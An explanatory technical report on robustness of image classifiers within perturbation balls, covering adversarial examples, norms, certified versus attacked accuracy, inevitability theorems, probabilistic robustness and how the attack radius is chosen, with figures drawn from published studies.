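# Robustness within a perturbation ball: what adversarial training and certification guarantee

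## The condition and the terms it uses

A classifier is robust within a perturbation ball around an input if it gives the correct class for that input and every other input within a small fixed distance of it. Ordinary training does not produce this robustness. An image classifier can correctly label almost every photograph in a test collection and still mislabel all of them after pixel changes too small to change how a person would label them. Adversarial training means training a model on the worst nearby inputs that a search can find. An attack is a search for a nearby input that the model gets wrong. A certificate is a proof that no such input exists near a particular one.

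Here, a classifier is a function f that takes d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns C scores, one for each class. The model's prediction is the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The test set contains 10,000 of them. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072 and C is 10.

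### How adversarial examples came to light

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could change a network's prediction more or less at will by making small changes to the pixels of a test image. They used optimisation to search for the small change that most increased the network's error, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The result was surprising because a tiny change to a picture cannot turn one kind of object into another, so a network that recognises objects well should ignore it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that on some datasets people could not see the difference between the altered image and the original. The same altered image also often fooled networks that had other designs or were trained on other parts of the data, so the fault was not specific to one network.

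Their own paper introduced a way to find such images with much less computation, by calculating just once how the error responds to each pixel. In its best-known example, which OpenAI later used to introduce the subject, a small calculated change to a photograph of a panda makes a network recognise it as a gibbon with high confidence. Each pixel value changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

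Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such small changes can have a large effect by considering a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every input may move by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move each one by the full ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then moves by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays small. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the score moves by about 9.6 if ε = 8/255 and the weights have an average size of 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for this calculation to be a fair guide. Their main evidence is that the fast gradient sign method, which assumes linearity, works on a wide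 variety of networks. That is decent evidence that linear behaviour is sufficient to cause the problem, but weaker evidence that it is the whole cause.

Here, an adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong and that lies inside the allowed neighbourhood of a given input. The definition is incomplete until the neighbourhood is specified.

### Distances and balls

Take an image of three grey pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with the values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80). Somebody changes it to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The change, usually written δ, is (0.03, 0, −0.04). There are three common ways, called norms, to express its size as one number:

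- The ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") is the largest single change, ignoring signs: 0.04.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The ℓ1 norm is the total of all the changes, again ignoring signs: 0.07.

The ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all inputs x' whose distance from x, in a stated norm, is at most ε, or ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. For an image with three pixels, the ℓ2 ball is round, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron. At ε = 0.04, the altered image above lies just inside the ℓ∞ ball and outside the other two, so a statement that a model is "robust at 0.04" is incomplete unless the norm is specified.

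The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls differ even more when an image has thousands of pixel values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the limits for its CIFAR-10 comparisons at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball. Shifting only one value by 0.4 stays inside the ℓ2 ball but is more than twelve times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither ball contains the other at these radii, so a proof for one does not carry over to the other.

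Computers store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by as many as eight steps, independently of the others. A value of 250 can rise by only five, because the result must still be a valid image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at this radius, which has since become the convention for the dataset.

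The case for a radius of 8/255 is that a picture altered by that much still shows the same thing, which is a judgement about pictures and how people see them. A radius of 1/255 would be easier to justify, because an 8-bit image discards any finer detail, and Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a classifier should not respond to differences that the camera or file format discards. That argument does not extend to 8/255, which is eight times as large.

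The ball is one kind of perturbation set, which is the set of changes that a claim of robustness covers. A perturbation set could instead contain small rotations or changes in lighting, and the same questions would apply. Most of the literature uses balls because they are simple to define and compute with.

### The margin and the condition

Suppose that the correct class of an image is "cat", and the network gives "cat" a score of 4.1, "dog" 2.6 and everything else less. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 1.5. If y stands for the correct class,

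margin(x) = f(x)[y] − max over j ≠ y of f(x)[j].

A positive margin means that the classification is correct, and a negative one that it is wrong. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which it is safest to count as a failure.)

Local robustness is then the following condition on a model f, an image x with correct class y, a norm and a radius ε:

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, the highest-scoring class at x' is y.

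The words "for all" cover every point in the ball, including points with fractional pixel values that no image file could store.

The condition holds exactly when the smallest margin in the ball is positive. This equivalent form is easier to work with because it depends on the sign of one number instead of a separate check at each of infinitely many points. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives both forms.

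Computing this minimum margin is NP-hard, and the running time of every known method increases very rapidly as networks grow. In practice, people bound it from both sides. An attack tries many points in the ball and reports the lowest margin it finds, which is an upper bound on the minimum. A verification method computes a lower bound that holds for the whole ball. If the attack finds a margin of 0.3 and the lower bound is 0.1, the model is robust at that image. If the lower bound is −0.2 instead, the two bounds don't determine whether the model is robust. If the attack finds a margin of −0.1, the model is not robust, and the point the attack found is a counterexample.

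### Constant is not the same as correct

Local robustness requires a model's output to be the same throughout the ball (constancy) and to be the right output (correctness). Constancy alone is easy to achieve. A model that outputs "cat" for every picture is constant in every ball, at every radius, and a verifier could prove it very quickly. On the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 pictures of each of its 10 classes, this model meets both requirements only on the cat pictures, so its robust accuracy is 10%.

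This happened in practice when Mądry and colleagues tried to train small networks against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the model's error and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. The networks learned to predict one fixed class for every image. They had enough capacity to classify accurately when trained on unaltered images, but not enough to learn to classify accurately under the attack.

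The distinction also matters once a model is in use, because new photographs come without the label y needed to check correctness. For such an image, a proof can establish at most that the output is constant across the ball, and that output may be wrong.

### From one image to a test set

Everything so far concerns a single image. To describe a whole model, researchers report the share of test images that have a given property, and they use four different properties. One row of RobustBench is particularly useful for comparing them. RobustBench is the public leaderboard that grew out of the paper by Croce and colleagues, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. The row describes a small CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained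 this network specifically to make its robustness easier to prove. The radius is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Term | Share of test images for which... | This network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | the model classifies the unmodified image correctly | 44.73% |
| Attacked accuracy | the model is correct and a given attack found no adversarial example | 32.64% |
| Robust accuracy | local robustness holds | unknown |
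| Certified accuracy | someone has proved that local robustness holds | 32.24% |

The last three always satisfy certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy. The first inequality requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never certifies an image that is not robust. Every certified image is then robust, though some robust images may lack a proof because the method is too coarse to find one. The second inequality holds however strong or weak the attack is. A robust image has no adversarial example in its ball, so every attack on it fails. An attack can also fail on an image that is not robust because it searches badly, and such images raise attacked accuracy above robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is at least as high as all three, because the unmodified image is itself a point in its ball.

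The true robust accuracy of this network is between 32.24% and 32.64%. In a test set of 10,000 images, 3,224 are proven robust and another 40 are undecided. Each of those 40 either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is robust but could not be proven so by the verifier.

The upper end of that range used to be higher. Zhang and colleagues attacked the network with 200 steps of PGD and got an attacked accuracy of 34.29%. The leaderboard's lower figure comes from AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks because different attacks tend to succeed on different images. It caused the network to misclassify at least 165 images on which PGD had failed. The network was no less robust than before, but attacked accuracy depends on both the model and the search,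 so it can drop whenever somebody writes a better search. A better verifier can add to the 3,224 images that have sound proofs but cannot remove any.

Despite the narrow range, this network scores poorly, misclassifying more than half of the test images before anyone modifies them. Its failures fall into two groups, a distinction that *VanillaBench* traces to earlier theoretical work. Ordinary errors, where the model is wrong on the unmodified image, occur on 55.27% of test images. Boundary errors, where it is right on the unmodified image but wrong somewhere else in the ball, occur on only 12.09% to 12.49%. By contrast, a conventionally trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% attacked accuracy, so almost all of its failures are boundary errors.

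The ordering holds only when all the figures describe the same model on the same test images, in the same norm and at the same radius. For example, a certified accuracy at 2/255 can easily exceed an attacked accuracy at 8/255. The model also has to be deterministic. If its output varies between runs on the same image, "the highest-scoring class at x'" no longer refers to a single class. Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers from their benchmark partly for this reason.

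Most published results do not give both the lower and upper bounds on the true figure. The lower bound, which comes from proofs, tends to be far too low when the network was not trained for certification. Croce and colleagues rank models by the upper bound alone because it is usually much tighter. The leaderboard labels this bound "robust accuracy", but this report calls it attacked accuracy, and the true figure may be lower.

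## Why a single failing point defeats the claim

Local robustness is much easier to refute than to establish, because it requires the model to classify every point in the ball correctly. One misclassified point refutes it, no matter how many others the model gets right.

### How many images a ball contains

If we count only images that an 8-bit file can store, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options at a radius of 8/255 (no change, or up to eight steps either way). The ball therefore contains up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. A computer checking a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27. Even at a radius of 1/255, the ball contains up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466.

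Random sampling cannot replace checking every image in the ball, because it only puts a likely upper limit on the share that fails, and local robustness allows no failures. If a share p of the ball fails, the chance that n independent random draws all miss the failures is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After n draws without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failing share is below about 3/n. For a million draws, that limit is three in a million, which would be excellent in many branches of engineering, but three millionths of 10^3780 images is still 3 × 10^3774 images. More draws lower the limit but never bring it to zero. If exactly one image in the ball fails, a million draws have a chance of about 1 in 10^3774 of finding it.

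This matters more because failures sometimes take up only a small share of the ball, even with the simplest kind of classifier.

### Worst-case and random changes to a linear score

Take a linear classifier with two classes, whose margin at an image x is w·x + b. Here w is a list of 3,072 weights, one for each colour value, and b is a constant. Adding a change δ to the image changes the margin by w·δ. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, the worst change moves every value by the full ε against its weight. The drop is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so

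smallest margin in the ℓ∞ ball = margin(x) − ε‖w‖₁.

This one subtraction settles the question for all 10^3780 images, and for the fractional points between them. (It ignores the limits at 0 and 255, which can only make the worst case milder.)

Suppose again that every weight has size 0.1, so the largest possible drop in the margin at ε = 8/255 is 9.6. If an image has a margin of 5, the smallest margin in the ball is −4.6, and the classifier is not robust at that image. At ε = 4/255 the largest drop is 4.8, so the smallest margin is 0.2 and the classifier is robust there.

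If a coin flip decides separately for each colour value whether it moves up or down by the full 8/255, most of the effects cancel. The margin changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε × 0.1 × √3072, or about 0.17. The worst change moves the score √3072 ≈ 55 times as far as this typical random one. To erase a margin of 5, a random change would have to land almost 29 standard deviations from the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random terms, puts the chance of that below 1 in 10^179. No feasible amount of random testing would find a failing image, but anyone who knows the signs of the weights can construct one directly.

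The gap between random and worst-case changes is widest when all the weights are equal. In general the ratio is ‖w‖₁ divided by the ℓ2 norm of w. For a classifier that relies on a single colour value, the ratio is 1, and coin flips would hit the worst case half the time. The gap comes from adding up many small effects, which a classifier of photographs can hardly avoid.

### The same gap in trained networks

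Trained networks are not linear, but Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured a similar gap in them in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and six classes of German road signs into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a separate small network for each problem. They also tested two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each ImageNet photograph was input as 150,528 colour values.

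For every correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the network's error rises fastest. They tried 256 step lengths in that direction, up to an ℓ2 distance of 5, and recorded the shortest step that changed the predicted class. Where this simple attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from each of four ℓ2 balls, with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the recorded step. An image failed the random test if even one of the 2,000 changed its class. The figures below are for test images, and those for the first three collections are medians over two-class problems.

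| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Road signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% | 70.8% | 66.52% |
| Attack succeeds | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Random test fails, 2 × attack length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| Random test fails, 5 × attack length | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
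| Random test fails, 10 × attack length | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The shares in the random-test rows cover only the images on which the attack had succeeded. For one CIFAR-10 cat image, the attack changed the predicted class with a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.94, which changed no colour value by more than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 2,000 random perturbations about ten times as long, only 83 changed the class. One that left the class unchanged moved a colour value by 1.83, more than the whole scale.

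The attack rates in the table do not apply at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, because the largest change to a single value on the CIFAR-10 problems averaged between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the pair of classes. The useful comparison is between chosen and random changes to the same image.

Sutton and colleagues also proved a result that explains well why random tests miss so many failures. If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance r from an image, a uniform draw from the ℓ2 ball of radius R around the image crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2). For a CIFAR-10 image and R = 5r, that is about 3 in 10^28. Failures were far more common in the experiments, where 2,000 draws at five times the attack length included a failure for 2.57% of attackable images. The gap may arise because real boundaries bend, or because the attack searched in only one direction,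 which makes its length only an upper limit on the true distance. If the true distance were a third of the attack length, the formula would allow about one failure in 1,900 draws. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often random tests will miss failures.

Adding random noise to the training images did not fix the problem either, so it is no substitute for training on worst-case changes. With noise of up to 0.5 per colour value, the network that separates aeroplanes from cars lost about seven percentage points of clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeded on 74.36% of the images the network classified correctly, down from 86.88%. For cars against birds, the attack's success rate rose from 86.08% to 98.32%.

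### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Sutton and colleagues' results leave open whether a better classifier could have boundaries far enough from every image. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved that for some kinds of data no classifier can.

The argument rests on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions is coloured red. The region within a distance of 0.1 of the red half then covers all but about one part in seven million of the surface. This holds for every choice of half because, by the isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere has the smallest such region, and even a hemisphere's region is that large.

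A classifier divides the sphere among its classes. If the region for one class, say "cat", covers at most half the sphere, the other regions together cover at least half, so almost every point on the sphere is within 0.1 of a point that the classifier does not call "cat". A cat image is safe only if it lies in the "cat" region and is more than 0.1 from every other region, and only a tiny fraction of the sphere meets both conditions. This is true whatever the shape of the boundary, so better training can't change it.

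The cat images could all be crowded into the tiny safe area, so the theorem assumes a limit on their density. If the images of a class are never more than V times as dense as an even spread, the safe share of that class is at most V times the safe share of the sphere.

Images with values from 0 to 1 fill a cube, not a sphere. For the cube and the ℓ2 norm, Shafahi and colleagues showed that the safe share of a class is at most

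U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. If the images were spread evenly, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 at most 0.03% of them could be safe.

But images spread evenly over the cube look like television static, not photographs. U is at least 1 divided by the share of the cube that the class occupies, and that share shrinks very fast in high dimensions. If a class avoided only 1% of the range of each colour value, it would occupy 0.99^3072 of the cube, so U would be at least 2.6 × 10^13. The formula would then guarantee nothing at ℓ2 distances below about 2.1, four times the limit that RobustBench uses. Real classes are surely far more confined, and nobody knows their U.

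The result is weaker still in the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 8/255, even for evenly spread data, the formula puts the safe share at no more than 500%, which rules nothing out. Shafahi and colleagues derive a sharper version for classes that take up a small part of the cube, but they note that some sets come close to the original limit, so a better proof would not remove the weakness in general. The theorems also assume that the classifier assigns a class to every point of the cube. They don't apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", although an attacker could degrade such a classifier by pushing ordinary images into that category. Finally, the theorems count every change of label, even when the altered picture has really become something else, and whether that can happen depends on the radius chosen.

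High dimension alone is not the cause. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the ℓ2 radius grows in proportion to the image width. They then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). The photograph classifier was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to photographs being more varied and less concentrated than digits. The experiment is consistent with that explanation, but it compares particular trained networks and so cannot establish the limit for all possible networks. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and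 the strength of the adversary.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues later estimated the limit from real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to measure a dataset's concentration from samples and applied it to several image benchmarks. The resulting limits were far above the robustness of the best adversarially trained models at the time. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the 2019 study concluded that concentration accounts for only a small part of the vulnerability of existing image classifiers. The 2021 paper adds that a limit calculated from the images alone ignores their labels, which its results show to be essential. The inevitability theorems are correct, but nobody has shown that they apply to photographs at the radii in common use, so they do little to excuse a particular model's failures.

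### A more lenient standard

If failures can take up less than 10^−179 of a ball, it is fair to ask whether they should count. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that training against the worst case is too conservative. It lowers clean accuracy, can require far more training data and involves a hard optimisation problem, and they blame a few rare perturbations for much of this cost. Their alternative is to choose a probability distribution over the ball, such as the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ. A model is then probabilistically robust at x if

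P(the highest-scoring class at x + δ is y) ≥ 1 − ρ, for δ drawn from that distribution.

With ρ = 0.01, up to 1% of the ball may fail. Even ρ = 0 is weaker than local robustness, because a single adversarial example has probability zero under a uniform draw and so would not be counted.

The tolerance makes a large difference in theory. Robey and colleagues analyse linear classifiers for two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of data, with an ℓ2 ball around each point. For any ρ above zero, the extra error compared with the best ordinary classifier vanishes at a rate of 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, but in the worst case it does not vanish. The reason is geometric. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary can pass at a distance of 4% of the radius from the centre of an ℓ2 ball and still leave 99% of the ball on the correct side. Leaving all but a millionth of the ball on the correct side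 raises that distance to only 9%, whereas local robustness requires the full radius. Almost any tolerance therefore removes nearly all of the difficulty, by ignoring the directions an attacker would choose.

They also construct a learning problem in which meeting the worst-case standard takes more training examples than meeting the tolerant one, and the gap grows as the tolerance shrinks. This proves that such problems exist but doesn't show that image classification is one of them.

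To train for the tolerant standard, Robey and colleagues draw random perturbations of each image and minimise the average loss over the worst of them. They compared this method with others on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (PGD) | Probabilistically robust, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
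| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| DALE, a variant of adversarial training | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

With the new method, the network withstands at least 99% of random perturbations on 88.55% of test images, 5.65 points more than the best alternative, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the PGD results are the strongest argument against using this measure for security, because an attacker who searches for a failing perturbation can defeat the same network on all but 0.71% of test images. An ordinarily trained network already meets the 99% threshold on 79.17% of images while offering almost no resistance to attack.

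The tolerant method also does not always gain much by giving up worst-case robustness. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, it met the 1% tolerance on 98.54% of images, while adversarial training with PGD met it on 98.34%. Its accuracy under attack was 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for adversarial training.

The objection fails because an adversary does not draw points at random. The rarity of a failure protects a model only if nothing steers inputs towards it, and an adversary can use gradients to do so. In the linear example, the signs of the weights show how to change each pixel to reach an image that random draws would never find.

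### Which standard fits which use

The strict standard suits cases where someone can choose the input and gains from an error, as with filters for malware, fraud or banned images. It also suits some cases without an attacker, such as software that adjusts a design to raise a model's score. That software follows the same gradients as an attack and can reach the same rare errors.

The tolerant standard suits changes that nobody selects, such as sensor noise or transmission faults. It is also much easier to check. By the 3/n rule, about 300 random draws without a failure establish a tolerance of 1% for one image with 95% confidence, and the tester does not need to see inside the model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2022 work as a chapter, has another chapter on a related quantile-based approach for models that encounter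 new conditions after training. The approach suits this problem because the conditions vary without an opponent picking the worst.

For a tolerant claim to be useful, its distribution has to resemble the changes that really occur. Uniform noise on each pixel is a poor model of rain, blur or a new camera angle, which alter many pixels together. The tolerance also has to suit the amount of use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each with fresh random noise, could make 18 errors a minute and still satisfy ρ = 0.01.

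## Choosing the radius

Local robustness depends on the assumption that every image in the ball has the same true class as the image at its centre. Neither an attack nor a proof checks this. Mądry and colleagues chose the ball as a rough stand-in for the set of images that look alike to a person, and left better stand-ins to future research. A robustness guarantee with too small an ε doesn't cover some changes that an adversary could make without anyone noticing. If ε is too large, the ball includes images of other classes, and a model that is robust across the ball misclassifies them.

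### What a small radius leaves out

Robustness learned at one radius often stops soon after it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained networks on the MNIST digits with PGD at four ℓ∞ radii, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then attacked each network at two radii and recorded its attacked accuracy:

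| Radius in training | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Mądry and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop just past 0.3 in their own MNIST network. So a good result at 0.3 is no evidence that a network can resist an adversary who can change each pixel by 0.4. If this were the only consideration, the best radius would be the largest one at which training still works.

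### When balls overlap

The radius can also be too large. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. A classifier gives the grey image only one class, so it cannot be locally robust at images of two different classes. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is at most 10%. Mądry and colleagues raised this point about a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The 70% came from tests using only the single-step fast gradient sign method, and Mądry and colleagues consider such tests unreliable.

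The same conflict can arise at much smaller radii. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture differ by at most 0.10 in every colour value. The image halfway between them is within 0.05 of both, and no classifier can label it both "cat" and "dog", so at ε = 0.05 every classifier fails on at least one of the two pictures.

A dataset avoids this problem if it is separated, meaning that any two images with different labels lie more than 2ε apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that a separated dataset has an accurate classifier that is locally robust at every image, by constructing one. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest image of each class and predicts the closest class. If a cat image is changed by at most ε, the result is within ε of a cat image but more than ε from every dog image, because every dog image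 was more than 2ε from the original. The classifier therefore predicts "cat" throughout the ball.

Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images in four collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes. ε has to stay below half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images, which is given in the last column.

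| Dataset | Radius they took as typical | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Upper limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images because one image appeared twice with different labels and another was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

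All four datasets are separated at the radii in the table. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair is more than three times as far apart as a radius of 8/255 requires. MNIST has less room at the larger radii used elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, and other researchers have used 0.4. A radius of 0.4 requires a distance of 0.8, so the balls around at least one pair of training digits overlap.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the images themselves do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Earlier work constructed a distribution on which the two conflict, but its classes overlap, and the result requires a radius that is much larger, relative to the distance between classes, than those normally used. The evidence from Yang and colleagues covers only collected images. A larger sample might contain a closer pair of images from different classes, though such pairs must be rare if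 tens of thousands of images include so few.

### Why existence is not enough

The classifier in the proof needs the labels of all the images at which it must be robust, including the test images, but a learner has only the training set. The measurements show that test images are far from training images of other classes, but not that they are close to training images of their own class, so a nearest-neighbor classifier could get many test images wrong.

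Trained networks run into the same difficulty. When Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images and 43.51% on the test images. Its near-robustness on the training images did not carry over to new ones. On Restricted ImageNet the gap was only about 8 points, but the radius was also much smaller.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped somewhat. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 test images from 48.58% to 52.32%. It also cut the gap between training and test images from about 43 points to 26, but much of that came from worse performance on the training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also describes generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the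 amount of training data.

### When people see another class

Separation between classes rules out contradictions between the labels in a dataset, but it doesn't guarantee that each label still applies at the edge of its ball. An image there could look like a different class to people, even if no dataset contains that image.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered within the ball so that people see a different class but the model's prediction stays the same. An ordinary robustness test counts this as a success because the prediction still matches the original image's label.

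Let ε*(x) denote the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class in image x. A model that is robust at x with a radius above ε*(x) must be wrong somewhere in the ball. A radius below ε*(x) avoids that error, but the model may then fail on larger changes that leave the class intact. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the bird perfectly recognisable, so no single ℓ2 radius treats both changes correctly.

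A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original problem. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a classifier could get every image right by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the class of the nearest example.

To find class-changing images on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 random test digits and, for each one, searched the training set for a digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size to align the two. They then moved the original towards that digit as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

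Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a class other than the original. At ε = 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. All the labellers agreed on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

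MNIST is separated at 0.3, but people still read a different digit in about a fifth of the altered images at that radius. Automatic searches can badly underestimate how many balls contain another class, as the gap between 37% and 88% shows.

Robust models did worse on these images than an undefended network. On the successful changes at 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and the network Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 never did, though the sample is small, around twenty images. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii up to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one, so a small radius reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

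A proof does not protect against this error. Zhang and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network has the narrow range between certified and attacked accuracy, also trained an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On all 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, including those on which people still saw the original class, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the labellers only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the wrong label for many of these images.

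Test accuracy does not reveal the error, because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, and the set has few images in between. A model can score well by using features that predict the label in this collection but do not define the digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, but the networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

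### Whether 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10

Tramèr and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used larger radii on CIFAR-10. In one, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. In the other, changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. The separation limit of 0.106 is about 27/255, so the 25/255 radius falls inside it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the standard radius in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 remained near 71% when clean accuracy was close to 100%. One possible reason was a shortage of computing power, so they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's error from its size and the amount of training data.

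They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, the fitted formula is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but slowly: halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second about 20 times as many images. The last term never shrinks.

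A second fit converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With 366 million parameters and 500 million perfect images, the predicted loss is about 0.64 and the accuracy about 78%. With unlimited parameters and images, the loss falls to 0.48 and the accuracy levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy is also about 90%. Reaching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

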